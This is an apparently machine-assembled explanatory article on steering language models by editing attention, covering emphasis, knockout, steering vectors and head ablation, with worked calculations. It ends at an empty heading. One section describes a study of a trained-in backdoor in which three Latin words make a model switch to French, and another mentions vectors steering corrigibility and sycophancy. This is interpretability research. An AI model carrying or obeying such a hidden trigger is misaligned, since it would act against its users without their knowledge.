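# Steering language models by intervening directly on attention

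## How attention works and where it can be changed

Attention steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model does while it runs. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and at every step a mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier piece contributes to the next. Someone with access to that mechanism can block attention between two parts of the text, switch off some of the units that compute attention, or give a passage more weight. The best-known alternative is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the user adds to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction. Neither approach changes the trained weights, and the user can remove either at any moment.

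*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) starts with a prompt that gives a biography of Mary, a doctor who used to be a nurse, and ends by asking for her occupation in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. On prompts of this kind, LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, returned valid JSON 60 per cent of the time, so a program that needed JSON would have failed on the other 40 per cent.

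Rewording the prompt, the most obvious fix, can make the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues put asterisks around the instruction, the share of outputs that were valid JSON fell to about 19 per cent, and with quotation marks it fell below 5 per cent. Adding three worked examples raised it to 85 per cent but made the prompt longer. These results are for LLaMA-7B, which is old and small, but larger and newer models have a related weakness. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a system instruction and a user instruction that contradicted it. On the simpler prompts, Llama-3.1-70B followed the system instruction about 5 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence that told it always to follow the constraint raised this to about 32 per cent, but the same sentence raised the 8B model's rate only from 7 to 11 per cent.

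Instead of changing the wording, the user could intervene inside the model. One way is to mark the words of the instruction and increase the share of attention they receive, as Zhang and colleagues' method, PASTA, does. Another is to compute a steering vector from the contrast between JSON answers and prose answers, then add it while the model writes. The effect of either method depends on how attention computes its output.

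### From tokens to a head's output

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then adds to this vector in turn, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Leaving normalisation aside, Zeng and colleagues write the final state at a position as the sum of the token's initial vector and all the attention and MLP outputs. The model predicts the next token from that sum.

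The heads of a layer work in parallel, and a model of the Llama-7B class has up to 1,024 of them in all. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three vectors per position from the residual stream. The query encodes what the position looks for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it passes on. For a position i and an earlier position j, the head computes a match score, the attention logit:

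sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the dot product is large when the two point the same way. A function called the softmax then turns the logits of position i into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over position i and everything before it, since the model cannot read ahead. All the weights in a row are positive and they sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values, with the weights as shares:

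oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A last learned matrix maps oᵢ to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result there.

The table shows an invented attention row for one head in the JSON case, cut down to five tokens, just before the model begins its answer. The two right-hand columns show the same row after a user adds 1.61 to the logits of "json" and "format".

| Token | Logit | Weight | Boosted logit | Boosted weight |
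|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 2.53 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 0.36 |
| doctor | 1.83 | 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.18 |
| nurse | 1.32 | 0.15 | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| json | 0.41 | 0.06 | 2.02 | 0.21 |
| format | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.14 |

Before the boost, the exponentials of the five logits are about 12.6, 6.2, 3.7, 1.5 and 1.0, which sum to 25. The first token therefore gets a weight of 12.6/25, or 0.50, and "format" gets 1/25, or 0.04. A span's attention mass is the sum of its tokens' weights, so "json format" has a mass of 0.10. Only the differences between logits affect the weights. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) points out that adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the weights unchanged.

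### The attention sink

Real models do put half their attention weight on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. Above the two lowest layers, every head concentrated on the first token regardless of its relevance. They called such tokens attention sinks. They suggested that because the weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is visible from every later position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calculates that a share near 0.5 on the first of 160 tokens is roughly eighty times an even split.

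An attention sink carries little information, yet the model depends on it. Xiao and colleagues let Llama-2-13B keep only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, which dropped the first tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when four line breaks replaced those first four, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning.

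A large attention weight is poor evidence that a token matters to the answer, and a marked span that includes the first token will show a large attention mass whatever it contains. An edit that reduces attention to the first token, the attention sink, may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the instruction. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), which boosts attention to chosen road users, protects a set number of initial positions for this reason.

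### How far a boost moves the weights

Suppose a span holds attention mass ψ in some row and the user adds a constant B to each of its logits. Write Z for the sum of the exponentials in the row before the change. The span supplies ψZ of it and all other tokens supply (1 − ψ)Z. Adding B multiplies each of the span's exponentials by e^B and leaves the others alone. The span now supplies ψe^B·Z, and the whole row sums to (ψe^B + 1 − ψ)Z. Dividing one by the other gives the new mass:

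ψ′ = ψe^B / (ψe^B + 1 − ψ)

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) bases its emphasis method on this multiplication by e^B. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula with a multiplier λ in place of e^B. Scaling the attention weights and renormalising is equivalent to adding to the logits, so "a multiplier of 5" and "a bias of 1.61" describe the same intervention.

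With ψ = 0.10 and e^B = 5, the new mass is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90), or 0.36. The span gains 0.26, and because the row still sums to one, every other token falls to 1/1.4 of its old weight, a loss of about 29 per cent. In the table, a little over half of the gain comes from the sink. The rest comes from "doctor" and "nurse", and "doctor" is the word the answer depends on. Tokens within each group keep their relative weights, so "json" still has one and a half times the weight of "format". Keeping the sink's logit unchanged does not preserve its share, because the sink has the same denominator as every other token.

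The formula is easier to carry around in terms of odds. The boost multiplies the odds ψ/(1 − ψ) by e^B, so odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9. It follows that one constant does very different things depending on where the span starts. A multiplier of 5 takes a mass of 0.01 to 0.05, and a mass of 0.50 to 0.83. Masses differ between heads, layers and positions, so a user who sets one B for the whole model is in effect setting a different strength in every row. He and colleagues avoid this when they amplify a span by choosing a target mass u and solving for the bias:

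B = log(u / (1 − u)) − log(ψ / (1 − ψ))

To bring a span from 0.10 to 0.50 takes a bias of 2.20.

A boost also changes the head's output, which is what the rest of the model receives. The equations of He and colleagues imply that the output shifts towards the weighted average of the span's values by a fraction (e^B − 1)ψ / (ψe^B + 1 − ψ) of the distance, which is 0.29 in the worked example. He and colleagues prove that the score of the wanted answer rises if the shift's direction raises it strongly enough to outweigh the curvature of the later computation. The mass formula is therefore exact for attention, but it doesn't guarantee that the wanted answer's score will rise.

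It also covers only layers that use a softmax. Some models include linear-attention layers, which write tokens into a running memory and have no row of shares to edit. For those layers, He and colleagues had to adjust the gates that control how strongly each token enters the memory.

### Places to intervene

The narrowest intervention changes a single attention logit. Adding a positive constant to the logit increases the corresponding attention weight, which is called attention emphasis. Setting the logit to minus infinity, which researchers call attention knockout, makes the weight exactly zero, so information can no longer pass directly from one position to the other through that head. Both interventions can target one pair of positions without changing other rows of the same head.

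Users can also edit the keys and queries from which the logits are computed. Adding a vector Δ to the key of token j changes its logit at a later position i by qᵢ · Δ / √d, so the size of the boost depends on the query. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) edits keys to emphasise parts of a prompt. Adding a vector r to a query changes the logit of every token j by r · kⱼ / √d. Luo and colleagues show that such an edit moves attention whenever this amount differs between keys, even though the user hasn't marked any tokens.

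Zeng and colleagues strengthen a span without taking weight from the others by multiplying its value vectors and leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the "json format" values grow fivefold, their contribution to the head's output also grows fivefold, while the contribution from "doctor" stays the same. However, the effective weights now sum to 1.4, so the output is no longer an average.

A user can also change a head's whole output. Head ablation replaces the output with zero, an average or the value from another input, which removes the information the head carries from every token at once. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises a gentler method, Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected heads along the direction that separates true from false examples.

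Changing the residual stream has the broadest effect, because every later head and MLP takes its input from there. Luo and colleagues note that such a change alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. A single term like B therefore can't capture the effect on attention.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues' method needs the attention scores of the heads it steers, and Guardieiro and colleagues worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct because it exposes both activations and attention scores. Someone using a chat window or a text-only API can only reword the prompt. The methods are therefore available to a model's developer and to people who run a model with published weights themselves.

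### Building a steering vector

The simplest method needs two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt if the token counts differ. They record the residual stream at the same layer in both runs and subtract one from the other. They multiply the resulting vector by a coefficient and add it at that layer while the model processes the user's prompt. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an early language model, more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

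A single pair also picks up whatever else differs between the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over many pairs:

v = (1/N) Σₙ [h(xₙ⁺) − h(xₙ⁻)]

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, xₙ⁺ is an example of the behaviour and xₙ⁻ is an example of its opposite. They are the same multiple-choice question ending in different answer letters, so the subtraction cancels the question and keeps what the answer changed. It would also keep any consistent difference between the letters, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises which letter stands for the behaviour. During generation, the user replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers away from the behaviour.

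Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effect around layer 13 in Llama 2 Chat 7B. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas the 2024 study added its vector only at the last token. Larger multipliers degraded the text. A claim that a steering vector worked is therefore incomplete without the layer, positions and multiplier used.

The recipe requires contrasting examples, while emphasis requires marked text instead. Emphasis can only strengthen an instruction that is already in the prompt.

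### Three tests

Reliability is how often a method produces the intended change across inputs. A method that works on one prompt, or for one behaviour, may fail on another. In the 13B model, adding Panickssery and colleagues' vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding their sycophancy vector, built in the same way, slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

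Targeting means changing only the intended behaviour. Turner and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity on sentences about weddings and on unrelated sentences. Their vector improved prediction on the wedding sentences and preserved it on the others. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) includes a useful control, which is to also add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If a random vector changes the behaviour just as much, the effect can't be attributed to the steering vector's direction.

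Side effects are any declines steering causes outside the behavior it targets. Guardieiro and colleagues score fluency and relevance separately, because a grammatical answer does not always address the question. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered models on MMLU, which covers knowledge in 57 subjects, and found no significant drop in performance.

For prompts like Mary's biography, reliability is the share that yield valid JSON. Targeting means that the format changes while the occupation stays the same. Side effects would show up as repetitive text or lost knowledge. Checking the format alone is not enough even for the unsteered model, because LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON in 60 per cent of cases but valid JSON with the right occupation in only 55 per cent.

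## Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Attention knockout can be used to test which tokens a model relies on. If blocking attention between certain tokens changes the answer, the model was probably using information that passed between them. In the prompt about Mary, a user could hide the word "doctor" from the position where the model writes her occupation, then check whether it still writes "doctor". Researchers developed the method to trace how information moves inside a model, and most of the evidence concerns that use. A few have since tried using it to improve answers.

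### The procedure

A knockout takes six steps.

1. Choose the reading positions, which will lose access to something. They may be the last token alone or every token after a certain point.
2. Choose the positions to hide from them, such as a word, a sentence or an image.
3. Choose the heads, either all of them or a few.
4. Choose the window of layers in which the cut applies.
5. Run the model with the attention logit of every chosen pair at minus infinity, and let the softmax share out the weights among the tokens that remain.
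6. Compare the output with an unedited run on the same input, using either the probability of the answer or the accuracy over many inputs.

If the answer is longer than one token, the user also has to decide whether to block attention while the model processes the prompt, while it generates the answer, or both.

The arithmetic of step 5 follows from the softmax. If the hidden span held attention mass ψ, every other weight in the row grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ψ). In the invented row for Mary's prompt, "doctor" had a weight of 0.25. Hiding it raises the first token from 0.50 to 0.67 and "nurse" from 0.15 to 0.20. Write v_H for the weighted average value of the hidden tokens and v_R for that of the rest. The head's output was ψv_H + (1 − ψ)v_R and becomes v_R, so it changes by

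ψ(v_R − v_H)

Hiding tokens from a head removes their contribution to its output and increases the weight on the remaining tokens. If the model now answers "nurse", the cause may be the loss of "doctor", the added weight on "nurse", or both.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using only prompts that the model already completed correctly. They blocked the last token from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of the layers in each. They then moved the window up through the model and recorded how the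 probability of the correct answer changed at each position of the window.

Hiding the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60 per cent. Hiding the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. These are relative changes, so a fall of 60 per cent would take a probability of 0.50 to 0.20. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position collects the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject later.

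A knockout locates the transfer of information but doesn't identify its content. Other tests indicated that the early layers, mainly their MLPs, build up facts about the subject at the last token of its name. Attention in higher layers then picks out the relevant fact. Hiding the subject from the prompt's last position in the early layers therefore has little effect, even though the model is assembling its knowledge of the subject in those layers.

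### Masking one sentence of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write long chains of sentences before answering, and it is hard to tell which sentences affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied knockout to this problem, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and mathematics problems. They hid one sentence at a time from everything after it, in all layers, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The result is a grid with one entry for every pair of an earlier and a later sentence.

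One example problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and finds that this needs only 19 bits, because the leading 6 begins with a zero in binary. The grid can help show which earlier sentences the correction depends on.

Masking keeps the written text fixed, so it measures how much less likely the existing sentences become, but not what the model would have written instead. To measure that, Bogdan and colleagues also regenerated the trace many times from a given sentence. The two measures agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of about 0.20 across 20 traces, rising to about 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Masking is therefore better used to choose which sentences to test by regeneration than to conclude what caused the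 answer.

Masking may also miss long-range influence. Suppose the model computes a number in sentence 10, repeats it in sentence 20 and uses it in sentence 40. Masking sentence 10 leaves the copy in sentence 20 visible, so the model can still use the number in sentence 40.

### Relay tokens

The same thing happens inside the model even when the text doesn't repeat anything. Attention in early layers copies content into neighbouring tokens, and a later position can read it from those tokens instead of the original. These relay tokens are the most common reason a knockout understates how much the model depends on the original token's content.

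In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that reads images as extra tokens. They gave it 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question, with the question after the image, and blocked attention from the last position to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the punctuation and answer instructions after the question could still read it, and the last position could read them. The drop of 0.056 therefore measures what direct attention added to this indirect route, and is weak evidence of how much the model needed the question. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since guessing on yes/no questions would score about 0.50.

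The result depended on the order of the question and the image. When Abhinandan and colleagues put the question before the image, blocking attention from the last position to the question made no difference, but blocking its attention to the image reduced performance by 0.096. With the question last, blocking attention to the image had not reduced performance. So a finding that the last position doesn't need to attend to the image may hold for one prompt layout and fail for another with the same content.

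Relays also form while a model writes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count coloured objects in synthetic scenes. When the model answered at once, hiding the image from the answer positions caused no observed loss of accuracy. Hiding it from the question's tokens reduced accuracy, except when it was hidden only in the highest layers, so those tokens had evidently picked up what the answer needed. When the model reasoned step by step, hiding the image during the answer did reduce accuracy, but the loss was smaller the later the hiding began. Hiding the image after 32 tokens caused about two-thirds of the loss caused by hiding it from the start, and after 64 tokens the loss was small. If the prompt also listed every object's colour in words, no loss appeared, regardless of when the hiding began.

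Osaka and colleagues correctly conclude that a null result, meaning zero loss, doesn't show that the information was absent or unused. Other routes can compensate for the blocked one. The average can also stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions, so a user should check individual answers as well as the average.

The practical remedy is to repeat the cut with more reading positions. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model one relevant image and five irrelevant ones. Hiding the irrelevant images from the last position alone corrected 3 per cent of the errors they had caused, while hiding them from all the text after the images corrected 47 per cent. The narrow cut alone would have suggested that the irrelevant images hardly affected the answer through attention.

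### Attention that lands elsewhere

Renormalisation raises the weights on the tokens that remain visible, so a knockout can damage the answer by changing attention the user never meant to alter. The risk grows with the hidden span's attention mass. Hiding a span with a mass of 0.04 raises the other weights by about 4 per cent, while hiding the attention sink when it holds half the mass doubles every other weight in the row.

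Huynh and colleagues may have seen this effect in one of their tests, which used a mask from earlier work. The mask stops each image's tokens from attending to anything before that image, including the other images and the system prompt. It made the model fail on 57 per cent of the questions it had been answering correctly. Because the system prompt contains the first token, the mask also removes the attention sink for every image token in the affected layers. Given how badly Llama-2 performed without its first tokens, some of those failures could well come from the missing sink, in which case the 57 per cent figure is weak evidence about whether the model needs attention between images. Keeping the first token visible while hiding everything else would separate the two explanations.

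Abhinandan and colleagues checked for general disruption by hiding a random stretch of text as long as the question. Accuracy changed by at most 0.008, so hiding that much text was not enough on its own to cause the drop. The check is incomplete, because spans of equal length can receive very different amounts of attention. A stricter control would match the random span to the question on attention mass as well as length.

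*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout that sets the hidden tokens' stored keys and values to zero, rather than setting their logits to minus infinity. A zero key gives a logit of 0, so the hidden token keeps some weight. In Mary's row, "doctor" would keep a weight of about 0.05, and because its value is also zero, that share of the head's output would be lost. A token whose logit had been negative would gain weight. Both methods remove the hidden content, but they change the remaining output differently, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

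### The choice of layers

Kulumba and colleagues studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. In Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers, three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French. They tested whether the model still favoured French after it lost access to those words.

Hiding the Latin words from the first layer onwards stopped the switch. Hiding them only in the late layers had no effect. As the researchers extended the mask downwards from the top layer, the preference for French weakened gradually until about layer 17. By the late layers, the last position's residual stream already contained the information from the trigger, so blocking attention between tokens couldn't remove it. If the researchers had tested only the upper layers, they could have concluded that the Latin words were irrelevant.

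A narrow window therefore risks missing the transfer, while a wide one gives little information about where it happened and disturbs more of the computation. Splitting the model into bands of layers and testing each is a reasonable compromise, but the results can't be added together. Huynh and colleagues repaired 19 per cent of the errors by hiding the irrelevant images from the text in layers 0 to 8, 47 per cent in layers 9 to 17 and 7 per cent in layers 18 to 27. These sum to 73 per cent, yet hiding the images in all 28 layers repaired only 57 per cent. The bands overlap in the errors they fix, so the middle layers can't be assigned a fixed share of the effect.

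Intuition is a poor guide to which layers to block. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a small text model that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. They recorded in advance a prediction that the model would read the names in the first third of its 28 layers. Blocking attention to the names instead had its effect in layers 14 to 17, and nine of their twelve scorable predictions failed. Attention weights helped locate the layers, since blocking tended to matter where the model attended most to the names (a rank correlation of 0.73), but for individual heads the correlation was 0.01.

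Searching many windows and reporting the best one inflates the result, so Khan and colleagues chose the window on two sets of categories and tested it on two others. The effect also appeared in those two, which is better evidence than a strong result on the sets used to choose the window.

### Controls

A run with a cut and its baseline must differ only in that cut. For example, when Osaka and colleagues test an answer-side cut in a model whose question tokens are already cut off from the image, their baseline has the same question-side cut. Otherwise the loss would combine the effects of both cuts.

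Beyond that, the most informative control is to make the same kind of cut on edges that shouldn't matter. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) is a good example. It uses questions such as who should present on Feng Shui at a festival, with three options: (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American, (c) either. The benchmark counts the associated identity as correct when an item belongs to a culture. That judgement is contestable, but the measurement doesn't depend on it.

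For each prompt they computed

S = log [P(c) / (P(a) + P(b))]

which is high when the model favours equal treatment. They then made a second prompt that replaced the associated identity with an unrelated one and left everything else alone. The difference in S between the two prompts shows how far the association itself moves the model towards naming someone, and any fixed liking for option (c) cancels out. They built 847 such pairs from 66 cultural items.

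The knockout blocked attention from the associated identity's tokens to the cultural item in two or three heads per model. The control used the same heads but blocked attention from the other identity in the prompt to the item. Across four instruction-tuned models, the knockout weakened the association effect by 12 to 24 per cent, while the control strengthened it by 5 to 6 per cent. If the model were merely reacting to disturbed attention, the control should have weakened the effect too. The choice of heads also mattered, since the same knockout in 400 random sets of heads from the same layers never produced a comparable drop.

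Cutting the control edge, which was supposed to be irrelevant, raised the measurement by 5 to 6 per cent, a statistically significant change in all four models. This gives a rough idea of how much any cut of this kind moves the measurement. By comparison, Mistral-7B's fall of 23.5 per cent is convincing, but Mistral-Nemo's fall of 12.3 per cent is more modest than it looks on its own.

Percentages can also mislead when the original effect is small. In the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, the cut in the same heads weakened the effect by 9 to 17 per cent. But the effect in base Mistral-7B was only 0.044, compared with 3.45 in the tuned version, so a 9 per cent reduction is a change of about 0.004, which could hardly alter an answer.

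Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that their test is partly circular, because they selected heads that distinguished the two kinds of prompt and then tested them on the same distinction. They also regard their figures as lower bounds, since later layers can partly make up for a missing component (self-repair).

### From diagnosis to control

If blocking attention between chosen tokens removes errors, a user might leave the block in place. That use has to meet a higher standard than diagnosis, because a block that changes wrong answers may also spoil right ones.

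Huynh and colleagues counted both in a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their numbers may not carry over to text. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from one image, and added five irrelevant images to each. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every rotated order. The model was right with one image but wrong with six on 2,323 questions, and right both times on 4,118. The table shows what each cut did in layers 9 to 17. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

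| Cut | Repaired, of 2,323 | Newly broken, of 4,118 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images hidden from all other tokens | 56% (1,300) | 5% (210) | +1,100 |
| Irrelevant images hidden from the text after the images | 47% (1,090) | 5% (210) | +890 |
| Irrelevant images hidden from the last position | 3% (70) | 2% (80) | about 0 |
| Everything earlier hidden from each image | 10% (230) | 57% (2,350) | −2,100 |

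The second row is a good result for an intervention without any training. Whether it would help elsewhere depends on how often irrelevant images cause errors. The cut repairs 47 per cent of the answers that irrelevant images made wrong and breaks 5 per cent of those that stayed right, so it gives a net gain only when irrelevant images spoil more than about one in ten of the answers that were right with a single image. On MIMIC, a counting benchmark where irrelevant images did less harm, the cut repaired about 70 answers and broke about 40. The count also leaves out the 2,611 questions that the model got wrong even with a single image, so it isn't a full measure of accuracy.

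A more basic difficulty is that the user has to know which images to hide, and someone who knows that could simply delete them. Huynh and colleagues had the model pick the relevant image first and then answer with only that image in the prompt. Averaged over the five benchmarks, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, against 51.4 per cent with all six images and 70.7 per cent with the relevant one alone. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but it depends on the model picking well, and LLaVA-OneVision chose the right image only 26 to 34 per cent of the time. The researchers' own solution was to fine-tune the model to give the same answer with and without the extra images, which reached 67.0 per cent and required no labels when the model was in use.

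The text-only evidence has the same weakness. Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that scores options and doesn't write text, tends to follow an option's name even when the description contradicts it. On 320 questions where Khan and colleagues had moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description 66.9 per cent of the time. Blocking each option's scoring token from attending to its own name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2 per cent, while accuracy on the original questions went from 90.3 to 90.0 per cent. Blocking the same token from attending to the question, the other options or the text had no effect, so the intervention is unusually well targeted. But replacing the names with A, B and C in the prompt also removes the conflict, and it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on a larger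 set of 951 questions. The data were synthetic.

Khan and colleagues also tried a residual-stream edit on the same model, erasing the one direction from which a simple classifier could best identify the name. The edit changed nothing, but they note that it was weaker than a random one, so the result doesn't show that attention is the better place to intervene.

Knockout has a clearer advantage when both pieces of text must stay in the prompt and only the link between them is unwanted. This is the case for the cultural questions, which would make no sense without both the identity and the item. Cutting the link had only a small effect on the actual answers to these questions. The four tuned models named the associated identity 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points less often, and their answers to neutral questions changed by about one point at most.

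Floro and Benedetto also made the strength of the cut adjustable. They took the difference between a head's normal output and its output under knockout, multiplied it by α and added it back to the knockout output. An α of 0 is the full cut, 1 is the unedited model, and anything above 1 strengthens the link. At α = 2, the models named the associated identity 1.3 to 2.6 points more often on cultural questions and lost 0.3 to 1.0 points on neutral ones. At α = 5, the gains were 2.2 to 4.2 points, but the models also began to pick identities on neutral questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.2 points on cultural questions and lost 5.0 on neutral ones.

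## Switching off or adjusting whole attention heads

Unlike a knockout, head ablation removes what a head copied from every token, including tokens the user didn't mean to affect. The user must choose which heads to ablate, at which token positions, and what to replace their output with. The choice of replacement can change a head's measured importance severalfold.

### The replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements with one it introduces. In the table, A(x) is the head's output on the prompt x.

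| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | the average of A over the task's prompts | What happens if the head adds its usual output, with nothing specific to this prompt? |
| Resample | A(x′) for a randomly drawn prompt x′ | What happens if the head has read some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | A on a near-copy of x with the relevant detail changed | How much does the answer depend on this detail passing through this head? |
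| Optimal | the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average | How well can the model do the task without information from this head? |

An ablation can lower performance in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the user wants to measure. It may also insert wrong information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. After resampling, for instance, the later layers receive an output computed from another prompt, and the model may answer as if it had been given that prompt.

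To illustrate the difference, suppose one head passes on a person's occupation as a single number h, which is 6 for doctors and 4 for nurses. Half the prompts are about doctors and half are about nurses. Later layers compute the log-odds of "doctor" over "nurse" as 3(h − 5), so the unedited model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on every prompt. The loss in the table is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability.

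| Replacement | h | Right answer, doctor prompts | Right answer, nurse prompts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.0000003 | 1.00 | 7.50 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 at random | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Every replacement deletes the information the model uses to distinguish doctors from nurses. Guessing evenly between two answers gives a loss of 0.69, and any loss above that comes from spoofing. Zeroing raises the loss most because zero lies far below any value the head normally produces, so the later layers respond as they would to an extreme case of "nurse". The head would therefore seem indispensable in a test that used only doctor prompts and useless in one that used only nurse prompts. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem, because zeroing and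 resampling both leave it at 50 per cent.

The mean equals the optimal value here because the rule is linear and the two occupations are equally common. In real models, the mean and the optimal value can differ a lot. Li and Janson measured all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John went to the store and Mary gave the apple to someone, and the model should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11 per cent as much loss as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. No replacement that does not depend on the prompt can cause less loss than the optimal one, so any loss the other methods cause beyond that is spoofing.

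The choice of ablation method also changes which heads look important. Li and Janson ranked the components by each method and compared the rankings with the one from counterfactual ablation. For the counterfactual, they replaced the names in the prompt with random ones. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zeroing.

Zeroing a head can push later layers outside their usual inputs for two reasons. First, a head's average output on ordinary text need not be near zero, and the later layers learned their weights with that average present. Removing it gives them combinations of inputs that may never have occurred in training. Second, zeroing tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Models normalise this vector before using it, dividing it by a factor proportional to its size, so everything left in a shorter vector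 counts for more. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this factor for one head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The factor shrank on all of those tokens after zeroing, on 99 per cent after mean ablation and on 91 per cent after resampling.

Optimal ablation requires the user to search for the constant by gradient descent, separately for each task. Li and Janson concede that it may also activate previously unused routes through the model, which would make a head look less important than it is. The mean takes much less computation and is a reasonable default. They computed it separately for each token position. When zeroing, they left the first token unchanged, because heads rely on it as an attention sink and it is the same in every prompt. If a claim rests on zero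 ablation alone, it is worth repeating the experiment with another replacement.

### Removable heads and backup heads

Early results suggested that most heads hardly matter. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig reported that they could remove many heads from trained models without a significant loss of performance. The same year, Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads of a translation model with almost no loss of quality, though they kept training the model as they pruned, which let the remaining heads adapt.

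Wang and colleagues (2022) found another explanation for such results when they studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. They traced the model's answer to a few heads, which they called name movers, that copy the name to the end of the prompt. When they ablated these, other heads in later layers began to copy the name instead, so ablating only the name movers would have understated what they do. Ablating only the backup heads would have made them look irrelevant, because they contributed little while the name movers were intact.

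Rushing and Nanda doubt that the backup heads are a separate kind of component. On a wider range of text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without ablation. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Plausibly, both groups respond to the same signal, and the name movers usually remove it before the backup heads can act on it.

### Self-repair

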